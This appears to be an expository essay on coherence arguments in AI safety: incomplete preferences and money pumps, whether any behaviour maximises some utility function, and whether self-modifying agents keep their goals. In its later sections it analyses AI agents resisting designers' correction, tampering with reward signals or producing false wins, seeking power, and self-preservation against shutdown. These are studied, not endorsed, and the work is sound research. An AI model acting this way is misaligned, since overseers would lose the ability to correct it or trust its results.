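John Wentworth makes the opposing case, though he originally argued the other side. In 2019 he proposed that a system with incomplete preferences could be seen as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade. Such a committee can refuse to swap the egg for the album or the album for the egg, and no trader can exploit it.

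Nau reaches a similar result in statistics. *The shape of incomplete preferences* drops Completeness from a standard list of axioms and finds that a set of expected-utility functions represents the resulting preferences, whereas a single function would represent complete ones. The set describes one agent, and doesn't mean that there are several agents inside it.

In *Why Not Subagents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that such a committee would do better by completing its preferences. In their example, two people choose a pizza together. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have no joint preference between anchovy and either of the other two toppings. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

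Suppose they share one pizza on each of 100 evenings. On 20 evenings they start with mushroom and someone offers them anchovy. On the other 80 they start with anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. With both vetoes in force, they eat 20 mushroom pizzas and 80 anchovy.

Now suppose they sign a contract before the first evening. John gives up his veto, and a random draw gives David a one-in-four chance of losing his. On average, John's concession turns 20 mushroom pizzas into anchovy, and David's turns 80 × 1/4 = 20 anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. They can expect 80 anchovy pizzas, as before, and 20 pepperoni pizzas instead of 20 mushroom, which they both prefer.

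Wentworth and Lorell generalise the trick to any agent that prefers A to B but has no preference between C and either of them. By randomly adding preferences, the agent can get A more often while keeping the expected frequency of C fixed. They conclude that such preferences are unstable, because the agent has an incentive to replace them, and that only utility maximisers have no such incentive.

They acknowledge that their traders ignore the future when accepting or refusing a swap, but consider it carefully when signing the contract. This is strange in a single agent, but it makes sense if a designer or a training process shapes the preferences of a short-sighted agent in advance. They also acknowledge that the two parties may disagree about which offers are likely, so that no contract suits both. A commenter noted that some trades can't happen. For example, if two people are stranded and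 a boat can save only one, no contract can later bring the other back to life. The argument may fail when it needs trades that are impossible.

### Does the gain require complete preferences?

In the comments on *Why Not Subagents*, EJT replied that the veto causes the loss. Suppose the pair hold mushroom and know they can swap it for anchovy, then anchovy for pepperoni. The veto leaves them with mushroom. EJT proposed a different rule, called Caprice, under which an agent discards any sequence of trades if another is at least as good by all of its utility functions and better by at least one, then chooses arbitrarily from the rest. An agent that follows Caprice won't keep the mushroom, because it could have pepperoni. It ends up with anchovy or pepperoni, so a contract can't improve the outcome.

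Wentworth answered that real agents seldom know which offers are coming. This is a good objection because nobody offers the pair both swaps on any one of the 100 evenings.

But an agent can plan for offers that it only expects. An agent with the pair's preferences could compare whole policies before the first evening. It would reject the policy of refusing everything, because the contract's mix is better by both utility functions. It could still choose either to accept only anchovy, which yields 100 anchovy pizzas, or to accept every offer, which yields 20 anchovy pizzas and 80 pepperoni. John's utility function ranks the second policy higher and David's ranks the first higher, so the gap in the agent's preferences remains. The example is a good argument for making plans and keeping to them, which the agent can do without completing its preferences.

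The contract never gives the agent, on any single evening, something it prefers to what it would otherwise have had. The agent gets anchovy instead of mushroom, or pepperoni instead of anchovy, and has no preference in either case. The contract looks better only when the agent compares its overall chances. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) study this kind of conflict in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Stochastic Dominance requires an agent to prefer a gamble that gives it the same chances of outcomes it prefers. Statewise Maximality allows it not to rank a gamble lower if that gamble is certain not to produce an outcome it likes less. Francis and Gustafsson defend Stochastic Dominance. If they are right, an agent with gaps in its preferences should prefer the contract to its old habits, though it can still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

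EJT also gave a case where an agent can reasonably pass up a possible improvement. In it, accountancy scores 10 for money and 0 for love, music scores 0 for money and 10 for love, and a better-paid accountancy job scores 11 for money and 0 for love. The agent prefers one career to another only if the first scores higher both with weights of 0.6 for love and 0.4 for money and with those weights reversed.

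Suppose the agent can become an accountant now or a musician now. If it chooses music, there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will offer it the better-paid accountancy job, which it would accept one time in five. Choosing music therefore gives it a 10 per cent chance of the better-paid job and a 90 per cent chance of staying a musician, with expected scores of 9 for love and 1.1 for money. With the heavier weight on love, music scores 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1.1 = 5.84 and accountancy scores 4. With the heavier weight on money, music scores 4.26 and accountancy scores 6. Neither choice scores higher under both weightings, so the agent may take the accountancy job now.

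A commenter still found this unsatisfactory, because an agent that chose music and always accepted the better-paid job would never end up with a career it liked less than accountancy, and would sometimes end up with one it liked more. EJT replied that a rule requiring agents to prefer every such gamble would give them cyclic preferences. The commenter later came to think that Caprice amounts to choosing a good plan and sticking to it, which protects the agent from money pumps.

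EJT showed that filling a gap in a short-sighted agent's preferences may not help, even when the designer sets those preferences. Suppose there are two equally likely sequences of offers. In the first, an agent that takes A misses an improved A, and in the second, an agent that takes B misses an improved B. If the agent takes A with probability p, its chance of missing out is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. If the first sequence instead has a probability of 0.6, making the agent always take B reduces the chance to 0.4. The designer therefore needs to know which sequence is more likely for completing the preference to help, and even then might do better to give the agent some foresight.

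Wentworth and Lorell's argument therefore counts against agents that use vetoes and don't plan. It is also a reason to check whether training fills gaps in short-sighted systems. It doesn't show that a capable planner will remove its own gaps, though EJT concedes that such an agent may have no reason to protect them. An agent that prefers x to y will usually resist having that preference reversed, since it would then choose y when it could have had x. An agent with a gap between x and y has no such reason to resist coming to prefer x, because it already regards choosing x as acceptable.

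### Whether the gap survives in behaviour

Some critics think the policy leaves the agent's preferences incomplete in name only. An agent that remembers its choices and acts consistently with them will behave more and more like an agent with complete preferences, whatever is going on inside it. EJT partly agrees. After choosing A over B, the agent has to refuse a slightly worse version of B. But it can still have no preference between A and a slightly better version of B, or between B and a slightly better version of A. Enough varied choices would make it act as if its preferences were complete, but it might take a very long time to face that many, or never do so.

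Petersen calls this worry trammelling and argues that it doesn't arise when the agent knows what choices lie ahead. Suppose a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, and it starts walking towards the hay. Its destination is now predictable, and it behaves like a mule that prefers hay, but it could just as well have set off for the water.

The harder case is an agent that doesn't realise more choices are coming. Petersen proves that if those choices involve only options the agent already knew about, its selection among the acceptable ones stays arbitrary. New options can force it to favour one option over another even though it can't compare the two, but only to a limited extent. If the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups, there will always be at least as many options left to arbitrary choice as there are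 groups. With a collection of eggs and a collection of albums, for example, the choice between the best egg and the best album stays arbitrary however many trades the agent has made.

Wentworth objected that this moves the problem to the start, because the agent picks a plan and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Safety depends on how the agent behaves once it is running, and in particular on whether it will spend resources to get from one side of a gap to the other. Petersen replied that picking an option once doesn't show a preference for it, since the same agent might pick differently if it faced the same choice again. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer Wentworth, because a plan to spend those resources could be among the acceptable ones. Petersen agrees that the rule alone doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

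A gap does affect behaviour, however. Petersen gives an example with A, B and slightly better versions of each, A+ and B+. When the options are A, A+ and B, an agent with a gap will sometimes take A+ and sometimes B. An agent that was indifferent between A+ and B would do the same. When the options are A+, B and B+, the indifferent agent must always take B+, because it prefers B+ to B and ranks B level with A+. The agent with a gap will sometimes take A+. An observer needs to see several choices from fresh starts to detect this difference, since a utility maximiser with suitable preferences could have produced any single run of choices.

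Economists have looked for similar evidence in people. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option an upper and a lower utility, so that some pairs of options can't be compared. They show that with an instrumental variable (roughly, an outside factor unrelated to what people want), even aggregate choice data can be enough to reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. They apply their methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

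Whether the agent that follows the policy has a gap depends on what its preferences are about. If they are about eggs and albums, the agent has a gap, and its memory only affects which of several acceptable options it takes. An analyst could instead define the options to include their history, as with the pizza customer who cared how a slice was obtained, and the agent might then count as having complete preferences. But this makes Completeness a weaker requirement, because a utility function that can assign high utility to any history of choices is compatible with almost anything an agent might do.

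## Checking whether coherence constrains behaviour

If a utility function can rank entire histories, an agent can trade in circles forever and still maximise expected utility. An analyst who wants to rule out a design should therefore name an observable behaviour that the coherence requirement forbids.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised this objection in 2018, using a construction from earlier work. Given an agent's policy, the construction defines a utility function that awards 1 point whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes for the history so far, and 0 points otherwise. The agent therefore gets the highest possible score by following its existing policy.

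AI Impacts applies the construction to a creature that only twitches on the ground. Suppose a robot can twitch or stay still in each of three seconds, and its program is to twitch, stay still and twitch again. If a sequence of actions scores one point for each second that matches the program, the robot's own sequence scores 3 and the other seven possible sequences score 2 or less. The robot therefore maximises expected utility, although it may contain only a timer and a motor.

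The scoring needs a small change if the robot's actions affect how long it lasts. Suppose the first twitch breaks the motor and ends the robot's run. Following the program then scores 1, while staying still at first and following the program afterwards scores 2. A commenter on Shah's essay suggested awarding nothing from the first departure from the program onwards. Staying still at first then scores 0, so following the program again scores higher.

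A robot that wants to twitch as often as possible has a reason to protect its motor and secure a supply of electricity, whereas a robot that twitches on a timer will just keep twitching until it breaks. Both maximise some expected utility, so a forecaster who knows only that a machine does this can't tell whether it will try to acquire resources.

Shah also asks readers to imagine a world without uncertainty, where an AI could predict everything. The axioms about lotteries would have nothing to apply to, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would require little more than a transitive ranking of outcomes. If advanced AI would still be dangerous in that world, the argument for that danger can't depend on the theorem. Shah does think people are likely to build AI systems that pursue goals, but bases this on facts about people and training rather than on the theorem.

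### What "coherent behaviour" could mean

The four axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment, including preferences about choices it will never face, but a forecast is about what the agent does over time. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, tries to extend coherence to behaviour over time, using the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco.

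If an outcome is an entire history of the universe, the traveller may prefer histories that contain a round trip, so the trip isn't evidence of incoherence. Under this definition, coherence rules out no behaviour, because any other series of choices can be explained the same way.

Suppose instead that an outcome is the state of the universe at one instant. Behaviour is then coherent if states can be given fixed values that make every choice the best one available, counting both the next state and what the agent can expect to reach from it. The traveller spent $150 to return to the same place, and so fails this test if staying put was an option.

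But no theorem requires an agent to care about states rather than histories, and many ordinary goals concern histories. Ngo describes an author who wants at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment may not show whether the author succeeded, because records can disappear or be false. Similarly, a musician who wants to play a whole song wouldn't be satisfied by playing the last note with a false memory of the rest. A definition that counts these people as incoherent is too strong.

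A coherence requirement can also be too weak to constrain behaviour. The traveller comes back older and with new memories, so the final state differs from the initial one. If such details can matter, the traveller never returns to the same state and no trip is circular. People normally ignore these details, but the axioms don't specify which ones to ignore.

Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions but still argued that forecasters should stop using formal coherence as a predictor and use an openly informal idea of goal-directedness instead. A commenter suggested keeping the formal idea but counting histories as the same outcome if no process that shapes agents, such as a designer or a training method, would ever distinguish between them. No such process would distinguish between two random orders of a robot's twitches, so no utility function could favour the robot's exact sequence.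 Ngo replied that this relies on empirical facts about which goals to expect, and that coherence adds little once someone has those facts. He is right that predictions depend mostly on those facts, but once an analyst has decided which histories count as the same outcome, coherence can still rule out some combinations of choices.

### Fixing a resource or a final outcome

Wentworth considers it misleading to say that everything maximises utility, because coherence arguments assume that the agent has resources and generally prefers to have more of them. An agent shows that it prefers X to Y by spending resources to get from Y to X. If it could have reached the same result with fewer resources, however events turned out, it has wasted resources and isn't an expected-utility maximiser in the intended sense. In the traveller's case, the resource is dollars, the results are cities, and the traveller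 wasted $150. The traveller needn't value dollars for their own sake, only something that dollars can buy. Wentworth expects to learn something from the same reasoning about a bacterium, which has to use limited energy efficiently as it swims in search of food.

Shah agreed that coherence has consequences if someone specifies a resource and assumes that the agent doesn't care how it is spent. He was criticising the argument that omits this assumption and goes straight from "the AI is intelligent" to "the AI is dangerous". Wentworth acknowledges that the theorems don't establish that suitable resources exist, and he relies on a separate argument that the same few means are useful for most goals. That seems a modest assumption about a bacterium, but using it to forecast that advanced AI will seek resources comes close to assuming the conclusion.

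Another way to give coherence some content is to assume that the agent cares only about how things end. Wentworth (2024), in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, illustrates this with a game in which a player has ten turns to change a whole number between 0 and 99. On each turn the player picks one of these moves:

- add 2
- subtract 1
- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone
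- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1

Only the final number earns points. Suppose the player keeps a table of how good it is to hold each number at each turn. From 23, the player can stay at 23 or move to 25, 22 or 70, so the entry for 23 at turn 5 must equal the highest entry for those four numbers at turn 6. If those entries are 30, 55, 40 and 62, the entry for 23 must be 62. A table with 50 there doesn't fit any way of scoring final numbers. An analyst can find this error without knowing which numbers the player wants.

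The test assumes that only the final outcome matters. If the player also lost 12 points for any move from 23 on turn 5, 50 would be the right entry. Wentworth shows that rewards and penalties along the way can make any table correct. Assuming that only the final outcome matters also leaves out many ordinary motives. One commenter gave the example of someone who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honour the whole time.

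*Coherence of Caches and Agents* applies the same assumption to choices. Its example agent always swaps the food it starts with: a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, or a pizza for a cookie. It could instead keep what it has. If only the food it ends up with matters, no utility function can make every swap an improvement. The agent could still value all three foods equally and break ties this way. Wentworth can exclude that possibility by requiring agents to choose randomly between equally good options. Without that rule, the swaps show only that the agent doesn't care which of the three it gets. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) also gives value only to the final state, and assumes that each action has one certain result.

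### Does coherence push agents towards goals?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that an agent is coherent only if its behaviour fits the preferences it actually has, not just some utility function that an observer can find. In her example, an assistant program signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes. The program might just like agreeing to things. But if it wants its user to have good gym access and more money, it has a reason to weigh those two aims more consistently, which would change its behaviour.

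Ngo replied that Grace doesn't explain which internal features count as preferences, and that her closest attempt at a definition falls back on behaviour. He compared utility to a character's health points in a computer game. It may be possible to prove that more health points are always better in such games, but the proof wouldn't help anyone design an artificial liver. The lack of a definition is a serious problem for applying Grace's argument to a particular machine. But Ngo's objection doesn't show that machines have no internal conflicts, and Grace's gym example makes sense without a full theory of preferences.

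Grace also claims that agents usually become more goal-directed as they become more coherent. She imagines an agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones. Such an agent might trade fifteen blue balls for a red one, then trade it back for ten, losing five each time. If it becomes more coherent, it will probably settle on a value of about twelve and refuse both trades. It will want much the same things as before and waste less in getting them. It is unlikely to start twitching on the ground or wanting one exact sequence of trades.

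This is plausible for the ball trader, but as another commenter observed, an agent could instead block one particular money pump with little effort and leave its preferences as they were. Even if an agent made all its preferences coherent, its goals needn't reach further into the future. A trader that cares only about how many balls it has at closing time would trade better that afternoon, but it would gain no reason to plan for next year. The usual forecast depends on the agent having goals that make long-term power useful, and pricing red balls consistently doesn't give it such goals.

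The argument also works only if the agent already has some preferences. In their exchange, Shah accepted that Grace's reasoning makes sense as an explanation of how an agent with weak goals might come to pursue them more strongly, but he thought the weak step was from being intelligent to having any goals at all. Grace also notes that people still make the inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years, although engineers have sometimes quickly achieved what took evolution that long.

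### Three claims about exploitation

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) separates three claims in the usual argument: advanced AI will avoid exploitation (losing to a money pump), avoiding exploitation means acting as an expected-utility maximiser, and knowing that AI acts this way helps to predict what it will do. Bales rejects all three as they stand.

He doubts that AI will completely avoid exploitation, because the benefits are small. A money pump needs someone willing and able to run it, and that person could often use fraud or force instead, which consistent preferences don't protect against. Removing every flaw also takes effort that could go into other skills, such as understanding the stock market. And maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable when an agent describes the world in enough detail.

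An incoherent AI may even have a reason not to build a coherent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences might prefer A to C and pay to swap C for A. The original AI would regard that as paying to make things worse. This is also a problem for Grace, since an agent's own preferences can give it a reason not to reform them.

Bales offers company boards as evidence that incoherence can survive competition. On a three-person board, suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, even if each director's preferences are consistent. Companies in highly competitive markets still use majority votes. Bales doesn't treat this as decisive. A system that made millions of trades with strangers might be harmed more by the same flaw. Goldstein,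 in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that language models are bound to be exploitable because of how they predict the next word. If so, their rapid improvement shows that AI can become much more capable without becoming immune to exploitation.

The link between avoiding exploitation and maximising expected utility fails at Continuity, the axiom for which nobody has a full money pump. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of a bad outcome, and the same amount to avoid a 0.01 per cent risk of it. The agent gets some protection for its penny and never accepts a certain loss, though the price may look excessive. Bales is less worried than EJT about Completeness, because he suspects its money pump works when the aim is only to model behaviour.

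Bales uses Shah's point against the claim that maximisers are predictable. Even an agent that pays to trade in a circle maximises expected utility if what it values most changes from one swap to the next. Limiting the utility function isn't enough to make the agent predictable if it can believe anything. The traveller who went round in a circle, for example, might have believed that a large prize awaited anyone who completed the trip.

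Bales would instead make the weaker argument that the effort put into developing AI will push it some way towards maximising expected utility, particularly in situations that it meets often and where exploitation is a real danger. To predict the AI's behaviour from this, a forecaster also needs evidence about what its goals and beliefs will be.

### What a prediction needs besides coherence

To predict that a travel-booking program won't send its client on the $150 round trip from San Francisco, a forecaster has to specify in advance that the results are cities. Otherwise, coming back to San Francisco with a sunburn and memories could count as a new result. The program's goal must depend on where its client ends up and how much money is left, not on making as many bookings as possible. Its beliefs about fares and destinations must also be roughly accurate.

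Training might supply the right goals. One commenter on Shah's essay argued that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn higher scores, would remove a preference for going in circles if the scores depended on later results. Another replied that the argument is good but is about training, and has to be stated as a separate premise. With that premise, coherence rules out the round trip whichever city the client prefers, so the forecaster doesn't need to know the client's tastes.

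Predicting that the program will seek power or resist shutdown requires a further assumption about the scope of its goals. Bales gives the example of a utility function that awards 1 point for every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many. An agent with that goal could nearly always use more computers and more time. An agent that cares only about winning its current game has much less use for them. The four axioms allow both goals.

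## Testing goals: whether an agent would keep them

An agent that wants to win unlimited chess games will seek more computers next year only if it still wants to win chess games then. If it can rewrite its own code, or build a successor to act for it, it might end up wanting something else. To find out whether it would, an analyst works out which of several possible successors the agent would approve.

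### Offering an agent a successor

A design is reflectively consistent if it would approve a successor of the same kind. Reflective stability is stricter and also requires the design to approve no other kind.

A satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan with high enough expected utility, meets only the weaker condition. Suppose a satisficer values only paperclips and has a threshold of 70. It can hand its factory to another satisficer, which would make 75 paperclips, or to a maximiser, which would make 95. Both options meet the threshold, so it may approve either. It might also approve a stamp-collecting machine that would make 80 paperclips as a by-product, so even its goal of making paperclips isn't stable.

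A paperclip maximiser facing the same three offers would approve only the successor that makes 95 paperclips. Its goal is stable because the machines that make the most paperclips are ordinarily the ones whose goal is to make them.

Whether an agent would keep its goals depends on which successors are available, what each would do, and how the agent, before changing, scores the outcome.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

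Omohundro expects AI systems to protect their utility functions because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions also work towards it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this motive goal-content integrity. He limits it to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, because an intelligent agent will often revise its subgoals as it learns. He considers the motive more basic than survival for software that can copy itself, since a particular copy may not matter if another has the same goals.

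Häggström describes the agent's reasoning in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). A paperclip maximiser considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Because it still has its original goal, it compares the options by how many paperclips each would lead to, and keeping the goal normally leads to more. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* makes two conditions of this argument explicit: the agent must care only about maximising its utility function, and must be able to predict that an action would alter that function.

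### Three ways to value a rewritten self

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models Omohundro's argument mathematically and finds that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

At each step in the model, the agent takes an action and then observes something. One part of the action, such as a chess move, affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. The agent can make nearly any such change at any step. Its utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and a score k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The highest possible total is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

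In the model, rewriting itself carries no penalty and the environment doesn't react to it, so a rewrite matters only through what the agent does afterwards. Ordinary learning doesn't count as a rewrite, because a program that changes its moves with experience still follows one policy for responding to its whole history. The results therefore concern changes that an agent chooses, and don't show whether a training process would preserve the agent's goals.

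Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Whether it uses the command depends on how it values the future:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function, but assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its actions.
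- A realistic agent uses its current utility function and takes into account that the new policy will choose its actions.

Suppose γ is 0.9, the agent earns 0.5 per step by playing well, and it would earn 0.05 per step if it stopped caring about chess. The three agents then value the command as follows.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of using the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
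| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.95 |

Keeping the goal is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 to each agent. The hedonistic agent expects to score 1 at every step after using the command, which gives 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well either way, so the command doesn't change the value it expects. The realistic agent expects 0.5 for the current move and 0.05 for each later one, which comes to 0.5 + 0.05 × 9 = 0.95 after discounting.

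Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. For a hedonistic agent, always switching to the constant utility function is an optimal policy. For an ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in a rewrite have the same value, so it may or may not make the rewrite. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are as good as the original policy's, judged by its original utility function.

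The proof for realistic agents works one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a policy that would act worse than its original policy after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so adopting this policy would lower its expected utility now. It therefore chooses a policy that acts optimally whatever it observes next, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. It could also adopt a policy that would behave badly in situations it will never reach.

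Hedonistic and ignorant agents can do arbitrarily badly by the standard of the original goal. An ignorant agent might damage its own circuits because it doesn't foresee the effect on its later choices. A hedonistic agent might come to care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, or it might become indifferent to being turned off.

But the hedonistic agent isn't making a mistake by its own standards, since the command does raise the total it is maximising. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, discuss a related case in which an agent tampers with an internal gauge of its success. They conclude that its final goal was always a high reading on the gauge, and that doing the task was only a means to it. Under that description, the agent has kept its goal. An analyst therefore has to specify the goal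 before running the test, just as one looking for a money pump has to specify the options.

Everitt and colleagues admit that their result for realistic agents is nearly tautological, since agents that maximise their original utility function will do well by it. The comparison with the other two agents is more informative. A forecaster who knows only that an agent is a powerful maximiser can't infer that it will keep its goal, because keeping it depends on whether the agent judges the future by its present goal and foresees the effects of rewriting itself.

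A realistic agent isn't necessarily safe either. It might tamper with the chess program to produce false wins, a case the theorem doesn't cover. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it would resist their attempts to correct it. It might also remove its own tendency to explore if exploring lowers its expected utility.

### Small errors that grow

The theorem assumes that a realistic agent always chooses the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies an agent whose choices can fall short of the best available by up to ε in expected utility. The paper finds that by step t, rewriting itself can make such an agent lose up to about ε/γ^(t−1) of the value still available to it, until it has lost everything.

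For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, so the most the agent can expect is 10. The worst-case loss is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45, and the full 10 by step 67. The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. Anything 66 steps away counts for about a thousandth as much as it would now, so a successor that will be worthless by then lowers the agent's expected value today by less than 0.01, which is within its margin of error. The agent is in effect a satisficer whose threshold is just below the best option, and it can approve a bad successor for the same reason.

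When an agent's knowledge is slightly wrong, its loss doesn't grow with time like this, whether the error is in its utility function, its beliefs or its discount factor. In the worst case, an agent that perfectly maximises a slightly wrong utility function loses about 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 for an error of 0.01. An agent with slightly wrong beliefs can lose about 1.65 for an error of the same size. All these agents keep choosing what is best according to their nearly correct knowledge, so they don't approve successors that look worse to them.

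These are worst cases in which an agent can rewrite itself without limit and no human corrects it. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate this badly. But real machines make imperfect choices, so the guarantee for realistic agents doesn't cover them, and they can lose a goal through a series of small mistakes even when they have a good reason to keep it.

### Whether other designs turn into maximisers

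A satisficer may replace itself with a maximiser, and other designs might too. According to Stuart Armstrong's *Closest stable alternative preferences*, it is almost a theorem that expected-utility maximisers are stable when they can modify themselves, but the claim has substantial caveats. Other agents must care only about the maximiser's decisions, not its internal structure, and must not put social pressure on it to change. Its own limitations must not affect its motives. It must not have problems trusting itself, and there must be no acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents that can't communicate but can reason about each other.

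Armstrong considers the converse somewhat stronger: an agent that isn't an expected-utility maximiser is under pressure to turn itself into something that behaves like one. The pressure comes from money pumps, so it depends on how often the agent might face them, ranging from none for a single decision to possibly a lot for trillions of related ones. But Armstrong assumes Completeness, and an agent with preferential gaps can avoid losses from money pumps by remembering what it turned down. Bales also pointed out that an agent with cyclic preferences may see a coherent successor as a change for the worse.

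Armstrong suggests asking which stable design an agent would turn into, instead of dismissing its current design as unstable. The answer may depend on how the agent is limited, since a shortage of memory could lead to different stable preferences than a short planning horizon would. Satisficers could turn into almost anything. An agent that roughly maximises one utility function might become an exact maximiser of another. A developer who values some feature of an unstable design can then check whether the feature would survive the change, and whether they could build the stable version directly.

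### When a maximiser would change its goal

Everitt and colleagues assumed that the environment doesn't react to an agent's rewrites. If other agents can see an agent's goals and respond to them, even a realistic agent may have a reason to change its goals. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, the maximiser should obey.

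Miller and colleagues apply the same reasoning to promises. Suppose an AI would gain 10 paperclips if Alice cooperated, and it promises her a reward that would use up 3 of them. Once Alice has cooperated, the AI would only lose 3 paperclips by giving her the reward, so it wouldn't. Alice foresees this and refuses to cooperate. If the AI visibly rewrites its utility function to include a large penalty for breaking promises, Alice can trust it, and it ends up 7 paperclips better off by its old utility function. The change has to be at least partly visible to her, or it won't affect what she does.

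Bostrom lists further reasons for an agent to change a final goal. Other agents may have preferences about its goals, or it may itself want to become, say, more compassionate. Storing part of its utility function may also take more resources than that part is ever likely to justify.

In all these cases the agent still chooses by its present goal, but it chooses to give that goal up. Miller and colleagues expect an AI that is far more powerful than everyone around it to keep its utility function. They think an AI with a few powerful rivals would probably make some changes, and one struggling to survive among many equals might give up almost all of its original goal.

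### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish it from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The usual argument for goal preservation appeals only to means-rationality, but they argue that abandoning a goal doesn't make an agent fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

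Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she stops, but she no longer wants a blue wall, so she isn't neglecting any goal she has. According to Southan and colleagues, she is never means-irrational.

One critic replies that Marian is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows it won't be unless she keeps wanting it. Southan and colleagues answer that means-rationality allows her to set herself up to fail at a goal she won't have when the failure happens. The critic responds that she is irrational because she passes up a necessary means while she still has the goal.

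The dispute is partly about what means-rationality requires. Way's *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason* (2010) defends the view that an agent must either intend the necessary means to an end or not intend the end. Dropping the end satisfies this requirement just as well as intending the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes the objection that an agent could also comply by giving up its belief that the means are necessary, which seems less rational than the alternatives.

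Way's requirement lets Marian give up the goal, but on the first day she still intends to have a blue wall and declines to do something necessary to get it. To defend her, Southan and colleagues have to treat keeping a goal as an exception to the usual rule about necessary means. The critic's position is simpler and seems more plausible for goals that take time to achieve.

Predicting whether a machine will keep its goal depends less on this norm than on how the machine scores its options. Suppose two actions each produce 10 paperclips today, and one of them also changes the machine's goal to making cakes. If the machine counts only today's paperclips, it may choose either. If it counts all the paperclips it will ever make, it will reject the change of goal, whether or not philosophers would call the change irrational. Southan accepted in discussion that keeping a goal usually helps an agent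 achieve it, and that AI systems might keep their goals for reasons other than means-rationality. The paper doesn't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals.

Even a good argument for goal preservation may support only a tendency. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow finds that instrumental rationality biases agents with randomly selected desires towards preserving those desires. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that even if self-preservation helps with one of an agent's goals, it may not help with all of its goals taken together. Likewise, preserving a goal may not serve all of an agent's goals taken together. An assistant might want to file its user's tax return and to follow the user's wishes. If the user hires an accountant, the assistant has a reason to drop the goal of filing the return.

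### Whether coherence excludes any goals

If agents tend to keep their goals, it matters which goals they can start with. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. A superintelligent machine could, for instance, care only about counting the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

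In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally and defends a narrower version. One counterexample is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. A consistent reasoning system can't prove its own Gödel statement, so the agent couldn't prove it after becoming that version. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years to check.

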